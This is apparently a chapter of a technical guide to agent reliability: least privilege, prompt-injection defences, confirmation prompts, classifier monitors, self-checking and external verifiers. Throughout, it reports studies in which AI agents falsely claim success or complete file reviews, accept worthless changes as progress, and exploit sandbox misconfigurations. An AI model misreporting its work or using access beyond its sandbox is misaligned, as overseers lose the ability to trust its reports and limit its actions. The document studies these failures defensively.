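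### Giving an agent less access

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its task requires. The agent fixing the date function needs to read the repository, edit the date module and run tests. It doesn't need the production database password or write access to `tests/` or `fixtures/`.

The limit has to apply to everything the agent can do, not to one tool. If the file editor refuses to change `tests/` but the agent also has a shell, it can change the tests from there. Making that folder read-only for the whole environment is safer. Builders also need to check that the limits work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports various errors in the configuration of the company's own sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs agents. Models had used some of these errors but had not compromised any outside system.

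Restricting one tool can also block a whole class of injection attacks. Attackers often use prompt injection to make an agent send private data to an address they control. Willison (2025) thinks the most protective rule for Anthropic's fetch tool is the one that stops it from opening addresses the model has made up. Such rules also need testing. Willison (2026) reports that a researcher later found a gap in how Claude's chat product applied this rule.

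Few studies measure how much least privilege reduces task completion. ComplexMCP provides indirect evidence, because some of its agents saw only a shortlist of tools. The shortlists reduced wrong changes only because the agents made fewer changes overall. With 30 tools instead of more than 300, Claude Opus 4's wrong changes fell from 7.4% to 2.3% of the number of changes required, but its right changes fell from 75% to 22%. It still made about one wrong change for every ten right ones. Gemini 3 Flash went from one wrong change for every 20 right ones to one for every 8.

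Those shortlists often left out tools the agents needed. A builder who knows the task can remove access that the task never requires, which should not hurt the agent's performance. This is easy for an agent that issues refunds, which can have a spending limit, and harder for one that investigates unfamiliar bugs. The bug-investigating agent can start with read access and request more when it needs it, as long as a person or a fixed rule decides whether to grant the request.

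### Separating reading from acting

An agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out is exposed to data theft by prompt injection. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft, but many useful agents need all of them. An email assistant, for instance, reads private messages, many of them from strangers, and sends replies.

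Such a builder can split the work between two model runs. For the bug report, it could go like this:

1. A reader with no other tools opens the web page. It fills in a form with fixed fields: the function's name, the input date, the expected result and the actual result.
2. The harness checks the form. The function has to exist in the repository, and the other three fields have to be dates.
3. The agent that can edit code receives the form and never sees the page.

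A stranger's request for passwords can still mislead the model that reads it, but that model has no passwords and can't post comments. It also can't pass the request on through a field that accepts only dates. If there were a free-text field called "other details", the model could copy the request into it.

The split prevents a stranger from giving the acting agent new instructions, but the stranger can still lie to it. A false bug report with a well-formed date will still send the agent looking for a fault that isn't there. The acting agent also doesn't see any details that the form has no field for, such as a remark that the bug appears only on one operating system. As a result, it probably completes fewer tasks, especially where the useful details are hard to predict.

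### Previews, undo and confirmation

Version control keeps earlier versions of files, so a developer can reverse a coding agent's bad edit in seconds. Email and file tools can also make actions reversible, by moving items to a trash folder instead of deleting them or by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes. If Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had only been able to archive emails, she could have moved them back to her inbox after it lost her instruction.

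Some actions can't be undone, such as paying a stranger or sending a tip to the police. For these, the harness can show a preview and wait for a person to approve it. The approval requirement belongs in the harness because compaction can remove a rule that exists only in the context, as Yue says happened to hers. A delete tool that required her click to run would still have required it after compaction.

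A confirmation is only useful if the user can see what is wrong. The Gemini agent that booked the flight for Carl Lee had to get the user's password five times, four times for share trades and once for the payment. The simulated user supplied it every time. A password prompt confirms that the user is present but doesn't show the passenger's name or the second ticket. A preview reading "2 tickets, passenger Carl Lee, total $1,870" would have given a real user a good chance of noticing the mistakes.

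Asking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Asking a person to confirm an action is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the interruption. The expected loss prevented is the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the person notices, times the loss if the action goes ahead. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $300, and the interruption costs $1 of somebody's time. A clear preview that reveals 80% of mistakes prevents an average loss of $4.80. A bare password prompt that reveals 10% prevents only 60 cents, which is less than the interruption costs. Frequent prompts also tend to make people less likely to notice mistakes, because they stop reading the prompts. Confirmation is therefore best kept for the few actions that are both costly and irreversible.

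An unattended agent has nobody to ask for permission, so some harnesses use a classifier, a model that decides whether to let an action through. Anthropic runs one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A check on finished work would come too late to prevent an action that can't be undone.

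Automatic blocking can measurably lower an agent's performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse for hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that, in Anthropic's own figures, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to hacking.

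With these models, when the safeguards raise a false alarm, a weaker model takes over and continues the task. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack happened on that fallback model. An agent that can spend money or delete data is probably safer if the harness pauses it after an alarm and calls a person, though this will leave more tasks unfinished.

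## When an agent checks its own work

Tight permissions limit the damage a bad run can do, but they don't correct a wrong patch. Something has to find the mistake first, and in most runs the agent looks for it itself. The agent repairing the date function runs a test after its edit, reads the output and decides whether to try again. This check can save a failing run, but the agent can also mistake correct code for broken code and ruin it by rewriting it.

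### What a check does to the success rate

Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability p and then checks it. Four more rates determine the outcome:

- The catch rate c is the share of wrong steps that the agent flags.
- The repair rate r is the share of flagged wrong steps that it then fixes.
- The false-alarm rate f is the share of right steps that it flags.
- The breakage rate b is the share of falsely flagged steps that it damages while trying to fix them.

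A step can end up right in two ways. Either it was right at first and survived the check, which has probability p(1 − fb), or it was wrong and the agent caught and fixed it, which has probability (1 − p)cr. The new success rate is therefore

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the formula in this form. Checking helps only if the agent repairs more than it breaks:

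(1 − p)cr > pfb

Take p = 0.95, c = 0.61, r = 0.49 and f = 0.10. Out of 1,000 steps, the agent gets 50 wrong, flags about 30 of them and fixes 15. It also flags 95 of the 950 right steps. If it damages a tenth of those, it breaks about 10 steps and comes out slightly ahead. If it damages half, it breaks about 48 and would have done better not to check at all. Small differences per step grow over a task of 20 dependent steps:

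| Breakage rate b | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95.0% | 36% |
| 0 | 96.5% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 40% |
| 0.16 (break-even) | 95.0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 18% |

The break-even point depends heavily on how accurate the agent is before checking, because a more accurate agent has fewer errors to find and more correct steps it could damage. With the same c, r and f, an agent that gets 80% of its steps right gains from checking unless it damages more than 75% of the steps it falsely flags. For an agent that gets 99% right, the limit is 3%.

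In this example, c, r and f come from a study of whole solutions, not single steps, and b doesn't come from that study. The example shows how the rates interact, but it doesn't predict how any real agent would perform.

### Ten agents at the command line

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, had ten models attempt the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, three times each. The harness never told the agents to check their work. To find out how good their checks were, the researchers had to establish whether each agent's first complete solution was right before the agent went on to change it:

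1. Three language models read each trajectory and marked the tool call after which the agent first had a complete solution. They also recorded whether its next checks exposed an error.
2. The researchers opened a fresh copy of the task and replayed the agent's commands up to that call.
3. They ran the benchmark's official grader on the result.
4. They compared the grade with the outcome of the agent's own check, and with the grade at the end of the run.

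In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in the proof language Coq. It wrote a full proof, compiled it in the next command and got an error in one line. It changed the line, compiled again without errors and stopped. The grader later rejected the proof as it was before the change. This run counts as a wrong solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

| Measure | Average over ten models |
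|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which it detected an error | 61.43% |
| Detected errors that it repaired | 49.36% |
| Right solutions that passed its check | 90.25% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% |

The agents hardly ever forgot to check. They missed many errors, though, and failed to repair about half of those they found.

The last figure makes the check look worse than it is. Only 32% of first solutions were right, which left many wrong ones that could pass. If 95% had been right, and the check had passed right and wrong solutions at the same rates, about 98% of passed solutions would have been right. A passing check is therefore much weaker evidence that a solution is right on a hard task than on an easy one.

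The catch rate also covers only the first round of checks. Based on these averages, repairing the detected errors would raise accuracy from 32% to about 53%, but the agents finished at 57%, probably because they later fixed some errors that the first round had missed. The percentages are also inexact, because the three annotating models labelled only 77% to 87% of a hand-checked sample correctly.

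The models differed in an unexpected way:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests this is because stronger models make "deeper" errors, while weaker ones make shallow errors that are easy to fix. But the stronger models also repaired about three times as many of the errors they caught as the smallest Qwen did, which this hypothesis would not predict. Perhaps their errors are harder to notice but no harder to fix once a compiler or test identifies them.

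### Training an agent on its own mistakes

A small model usually learns from a stronger one, the teacher, by training on the teacher's complete runs. It therefore learns to check and repair the teacher's mistakes, which differ from its own. Luo and colleagues instead let the small model work until it had a complete solution, then had the teacher, GLM-5.2, check the solution, repair it and check it again. They kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution and trained the small model on the teacher's part alone.

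They compared the two methods on the same tasks, with about 7,500 examples for each model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Teacher's complete runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
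| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method raised success on TerminalBench by 10 to 17 points. Training on complete runs helped less and made all three models worse at repairing real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a kind of task not in the training set. Better checking accounts for only part of the new method's gain, because the models' first complete solutions also improved, by 5.5 points on average. The work after that added another 7.2 points.

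After this training, the models turned a right solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs. The breakage rate could still be high, because only about a quarter of first solutions were right. If the models falsely flagged a tenth of those, as the untrained ones did, that would be about 2.5% of runs, and they could have broken most of the flagged solutions while staying under 2%.

### The older dispute over self-correction

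Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether models can correct themselves. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model write an answer, criticise it and revise it. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and speeding up code. In *Reflexion* (2023), agents wrote down lessons from a failed attempt before trying again, which improved success by 22% in a text game about household tasks.

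*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on questions with one right answer. GPT-4's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. The paper also found flaws in the earlier work. Some experiments, including those in *Reflexion*, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised a right answer. In one of the tasks from *Self-Refine*, the revision request explained the task better than the original prompt did. With a better original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

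The results conflict less than they seem to. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no gain in mathematics, because the models rarely detected their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Models can often identify ways to make a dialogue livelier, but they are worse at recognizing a wrong calculation. The agents in *Reflexion* also got information from their environment about what had gone wrong.

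### How often models break right answers

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without new information. Zhang then measured the share of right answers that became wrong (fb in the formula) and the share of wrong answers that became right (cr).

| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
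|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 80% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading questions | 86% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one broke its right answers more than three times as often, yet it gained 25 points while the larger one lost accuracy. The smaller model simply had few right answers to break. (A score of 17% is very low for this model in school mathematics, so the second attempt may mainly have made up for a poor first prompt.)

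Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang tried five wordings of the request to revise on the reading questions with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request lowered it less than requests that pushed the model to change its answer.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) contains enough figures for a rough estimate of the missing breakage rate. Models checking their own answers flagged 75.7% of the wrong ones and 25.1% of the right ones. They corrected 10.8% of all initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of all initially right ones. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives a repair rate of about 14% and a breakage rate of about 16% among flagged answers. The estimate is rough because the models checked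 their answers over several rounds.

At these rates, including a breakage rate of 16%, checking helps only if fewer than about 73% of answers are right at first. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would lose about three points of accuracy per step by checking.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that seem doubtful. Zhang trained small programs to judge from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause and effect, however, revising everything would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records that every program was tested on fresh examples.

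### Checks before a mistake spreads

An agent can check its work at many points in a run. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, let an automated search decide where. A language model read the records of failed runs and proposed changes to the harness, such as a new check, and the system kept a set of changes only if it improved the results. All the self-checks that it kept apply early in a run:

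| Benchmark | What the agent or harness checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench, questions about long agent runs | That a note agrees with the record it summarises | When the agent saves the note |
| LoCoMo, questions about long conversations | That retrieved passages support each claim | When the agent combines partial answers |
| UltraHorizon, finding hidden rules by experiment | That a proposed rule fits every logged observation | Before the agent commits to the rule |
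| Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, command-line tasks | That the agent has written down what must stay true, and a script to test it | Before the first edit of an existing file |

In development, the check on AMA-Bench repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. When the researchers switched off only the self-checks in two finished harnesses, scores fell from 70.8 to 64.1 on part of UltraHorizon and from 75.1% to 73.2% on LoCoMo. These drops are about half of what the new harnesses had gained over the original one. There is less evidence for the check on Terminal-Bench, which had nothing to refuse in development because another instruction already made the agent write the script first.

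Auditing finished answers made more of them worse than better on both AMA-Bench and LoCoMo. On AMA-Bench, an auditor compared all 120 answers with the raw records and rewrote 82, correcting 5 wrong answers and making 9 right ones wrong. Only about 36 answers were right beforehand, so the auditor spoiled about a quarter of the right answers and corrected about 6% of the wrong ones. On LoCoMo, an auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer could not be confirmed.

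These counts are small enough that chance could explain either result, and the models used, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are far from the best available. A more cautious auditor on AMA-Bench repaired 6 answers and broke 4. It checked only questions about counts and states, and kept the draft answer unless the record contradicted it. On LoCoMo, a harness with auditors scored slightly higher overall than the one the search kept, although the two also differed in other ways. The evidence for early checks is therefore stronger than the evidence against late ones.

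Early checks probably work better because they are easier. The model can check a note by comparing one statement with one passage, but to check a final answer it may have to repeat all the reasoning behind it, with the same chance of going wrong. Fixing an error early also keeps it out of later steps.

Some early checks also failed. One on UltraHorizon prevented the agent from committing to a rule until it had gathered enough evidence. This check delayed the agent in every episode and lowered the score by 10 points. The development notes summarize the problem as "verification rejects, it cannot identify", meaning that an agent that learns its rule is wrong still has to find the right one.

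The search on Terminal-Bench also included agents that wrote and graded their own tests. These tests tended to repeat the assumptions in the code. For example, an agent that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year will write a test that counts 29 February 1900 as a valid date, and its faulty date function will pass.

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

Some agents run for weeks in a loop, making a change, judging whether it helped and moving on to the next. If the agent judges wrongly, it can keep reporting progress while the results get worse. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a website to get more people to sign up. A simulation that the agent couldn't see calculated signups from the page's actual features, such as its size and the number of steps in the form.

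The agent reported that its change was an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. In one run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, mainly by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added customer praise and an email field, and signups fell to 91, but the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

Park and Choi varied who decided whether to keep each change, with three runs of six cycles for each arrangement. All runs started at about 33 signups:

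| Who decided | Changes without a gain that it accepted | Real improvements it rejected | Signups at best | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 37.5% | 100 | 87 |
| The measured number of signups | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The zeros in the last row were guaranteed, because the rule accepted a change only if signups rose. The useful result is in the middle row, where the stronger model still made many mistakes in both directions even though it was told to be sceptical and warned that decorative additions could backfire.

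The stronger model had little chance of doing better, because the researchers had invented the simulated users and it had no information about what those users disliked. In a second task, success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. There the stronger model accepted no useless changes, whereas half of the changes the agent accepted brought no gain. A careful reader can judge work against a written requirement, but it can judge an effect on the outside world only if it has been shown that effect.

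This is a small pilot with one agent. Its measure also had a flaw common in real measures. It counted removing email verification as an improvement, even though some of the extra signups might have been fake.

### False reports of success

An agent that fails to notice its mistake usually reports success in its last message. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In a typical case, an airline agent says it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

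The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely reported success in 616 of those, or about 6% of all conversations. False reports made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have exposed mistakes before the agent finished. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks allowed such checks.

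The rate of false success reports also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned at length about why an action should have worked but didn't check whether it had. On AppWorld, much older models claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported a result.

A second language model that only reads the conversation is a poor safeguard. Advani had five models judge whether agents had completed their tasks, using several prompts. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as true. A simple program trained to recognise suspicious wording scored 0.83. When it flagged 10% of conversations for review, it found 72% of the false reports of success, compared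 with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its alarms were false, and it needs new training examples for each kind of work.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a simpler question, whether an agent did the work it says it did. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how they had done the review. All the files fitted into the context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent or a sub-agent.

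| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those. An agent can have good reasons to search a repository selectively, but then it shouldn't say that it opened every file. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

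An agent could have avoided these false reports by comparing the list of files with its own tool calls, which were already in its context. A harness could easily make the same comparison without using the model, as with the independent checks in the next section.

### When more checking stops helping

Builders have often responded to such failures by adding "double-check your answer" to the standing instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* now advises removing such lines for that model, along with separate verification steps in older harnesses. According to the company, Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, and explicit instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" make it check too much. Anthropic says removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality".

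Anthropic gives no figures, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The agents in the terminal study already checked 99.53% of their solutions, so a reminder to check could hardly have raised that rate. They lacked the ability to find and repair more errors, which a general reminder doesn't supply. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85% to 95% of the rechecks in models' reasoning merely confirmed an earlier step, which means that each additional recheck has few errors left to find. That alone doesn't make the rechecks wasteful, since most checks on mostly correct work should confirm it.

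Opus 5 checks its work unprompted, but in file reviews it still left files unread in 61% of its runs and claimed a complete review in most of those, which shows the limits of the advice. It may recheck its reasoning thoroughly without checking whether it has opened every file. A builder who removes "double-check your answer" can replace it with a specific requirement, such as listing any files the agent didn't open or testing the years 1900 and 2000.

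A builder can easily measure the effect of either instruction on a sample of tasks with known answers. The builder saves the agent's result before and after the extra check, then counts the wrong results the check corrected and the right ones it made wrong. Both counts are needed because average accuracy stays the same if the check corrects five answers and makes five others wrong.

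## Checks that do not depend on the agent's own judgement

An agent that misunderstands a task will often repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. A builder can reduce this problem by letting something else decide whether the work is right. Researchers call whatever makes that decision a verifier. These are the main kinds, starting with the one that relies least on judgement:

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
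|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem expresses what the user wanted |
| Running the result | The result works on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the user wanted this behaviour |
| Tests written in advance | The result meets the requirements that the tests' author thought of | Requirements the author forgot or got wrong |
| Tests written by an agent | The result fits that agent's understanding of the task | Whether the agent understood the task |
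| Another model's opinion | The result looks right to that model | Anything the model couldn't see, or also gets wrong |

A proof checker could establish that the developer's date function follows the Gregorian leap-year rule for every year. Running the function would be nearly as good here, because the Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, and a program can compare all 146,097 days of one cycle with a trusted calendar. But neither check would reveal a problem with old British records. Britain kept the Julian calendar until 1752, so 29 February 1700 was a real date there, and a function that follows the Gregorian rule rejects it. If the developer needs the function to handle those records, following the Gregorian rule was the wrong goal, and any check based on that goal will miss the mistake.

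### A proof with 29,511 checked theorems

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the review, a mathematician's question exposed a gap, which took about a year to repair. A proof assistant such as Lean can check mechanically that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but someone first has to write the whole proof in its language, including steps that a mathematician would skip.

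Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days. Their proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. People occasionally suggested priorities. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents worked through a shared platform called Prove2Me:

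1. An agent writes a statement that would help to prove a larger one, and the platform adds it to a graph of everything still to prove.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written.
3. An agent writes a proof, which may assume the statements below it in the graph.
4. Lean accepts the proof or returns an error, in which case the agent can try again.
5. Once everything below a statement has a proof too, the platform marks the statement as proved.

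The final theorem depends on 29,511 smaller ones. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nothing checked them, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%. Lean checks each proof, so a wrong one wastes time but never becomes part of the result.

The agents can't learn from Lean that a statement they are trying to prove is false, so they relied on one another's judgement, which sometimes failed. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a case that it hadn't calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to write a proof. If both agents had missed the error, the team would have wasted effort trying to prove the lemma, but the error would not have made the final theorem wrong.

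Even with a perfect checker, agents in several earlier attempts lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, whose graph showed every agent what was left to do, much like the task records that builders keep outside the context. Newer models may need less specialised help. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database.

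The platform's "proved" mark also needed checking, because Prove2Me compiles each proof separately. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the result used any unproved assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version. This check mattered because agents wrote almost everything else, and a subtly changed statement could be much easier to prove. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted the proof.

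The proof's quality is worse in the respects Lean doesn't check. By Claude's own later assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean required repairing 19% of the proof files individually. The famous theorems the proof relies on appear only in the special cases it needed, so other mathematicians can't cite them as general results.

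### Why most tasks have no proof checker

Mathlib already contained a short, exact statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most requests to agents have no such statement. To check formally that a report covers "the main risks to our business", somebody would have to define which risks are the main ones. The report's accuracy also depends on facts about the world, such as last year's revenue, that cannot be derived from axioms.

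Software falls in between. A programmer can write the leap-year rule formally, but formally describing the whole date module would take a lot of work, and the programmer could forget the same cases the agent did. Builders therefore mostly run the code against tests.

Tests written in advance can't have been adapted to the agent's work, but they contain more mistakes than their use in benchmarks might suggest. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject a valid solution. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed the screening, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

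*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discarded 45 of its initial 267 benchmark tasks because their official checks were faulty. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the grading program counted skipped tests as passes. A harness that checks a test report only for failures can make the same mistake, so it should also confirm that every test ran.

### Tests that an agent writes

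If nobody has written tests, a builder can ask an agent to write them. *VerifierBench* measures how well this works on 222 tasks, such as calling the right functions, changing a customer's booking and repairing code. The agent gets the instructions and environment for a task, but instead of doing the task, it writes a program to judge other agents' solutions. The benchmark then runs these programs on a total of 4,993 hidden test cases. Some are correct solutions, including unusual ones, and the rest contain ordinary errors or deliberate attempts to fool the program.

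| Model that wrote the verifier | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. On average, their verifiers accepted 79% of right solutions on function-calling tasks, 40% on code repair tasks and 28% on tasks that required bringing a system into the right state. There are usually many valid ways to repair a program, and a verifier has to accept all of them.

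In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent had tested the verifier on its own sample solution, but that solution didn't use the query. The test failed for another reason, and the agent submitted the verifier anyway, admitting that it had not finished checking. In a shopping task, a verifier used a list of keywords to recognise office items. The list didn't include headphones, so the verifier also rejected all nine correct solutions.

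False rejections come mostly from a minority of verifiers, so a 67% acceptance rate for right solutions does not mean that each one has a two-in-three chance of being accepted. In a separate set of runs, between 68 and 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 verifiers rejected every solution they received, right or wrong, and these caused over 93% of all false rejections. This makes the problem easier to detect. If a verifier has never accepted anything, the builder should suspect the verifier before sending the agent back to try again.

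*Veritas* is a harness designed to help an agent write better verifiers. It gives the agent a list of the evidence available to the verifier when it runs, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline bookings, and nine short principles, such as judging outcomes and ignoring details that the task leaves open. The agent gets one chance to repair a verifier that crashes or accepts a solution known to be wrong.

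According to the evidence list, the agent should trust the state of the system over the solver's own account, because the solver may falsely report success. In one customer-service task, a verifier written without this guidance accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database showed that no identity check had taken place.

The researchers compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of official graders whose faults they had first tried to remove. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

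κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of solutions on which the two verdicts agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement and the verdicts agree on 90% of solutions, kappa is 0.8. A missing verdict counted as a disagreement. All harnesses in this table used the same open model, GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
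|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The gains are modest, and each configuration ran only once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

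False rejections remained the main problem. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. Its repair step probably contributes, since it responds to verifiers that are too lenient but can't detect ones that are too strict. Extra information can make the problem worse. When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the evidence list and the rules, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 of the same harness with no additions. The agent wrote more checks, and these rejected correct solutions.

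*Veritas* and *VerifierBench* found the same bias using different harnesses, though the two studies are not fully independent because three researchers worked on both. If a verifier is strict enough, an agent loop never ends, or ends only after the agent has changed a good solution to pass a mistaken test.

### Whether the verifier has to be a different model

Even a good test can check only part of a report or spreadsheet. The usual alternative is to ask a second model for its opinion, and builders often assume that this model should be different from the first or stronger. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can improve its own work when it has better ways to check it.

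The model first attempts each task ten times. The harness then starts new sessions of the same model with access to all ten attempts, the source files, and tools for reading documents and running code. It also gives them 18 short, human-written checking guides that cover typical errors, such as using an outdated version of a document.

Suppose the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, citing a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, citing the final report. One session looks for disagreements between the attempts. It checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million. Another session looks for mistakes that all the attempts share. It checks the source and finds that the amounts are in euros. A third session receives both sets of findings, picks the attempt that gives 120 million, and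 changes the currency from dollars to euros.

The researchers tested this on five benchmarks of office work and coding. The table gives average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Choose the attempt that agrees most with the others | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| The model reads all ten and chooses one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
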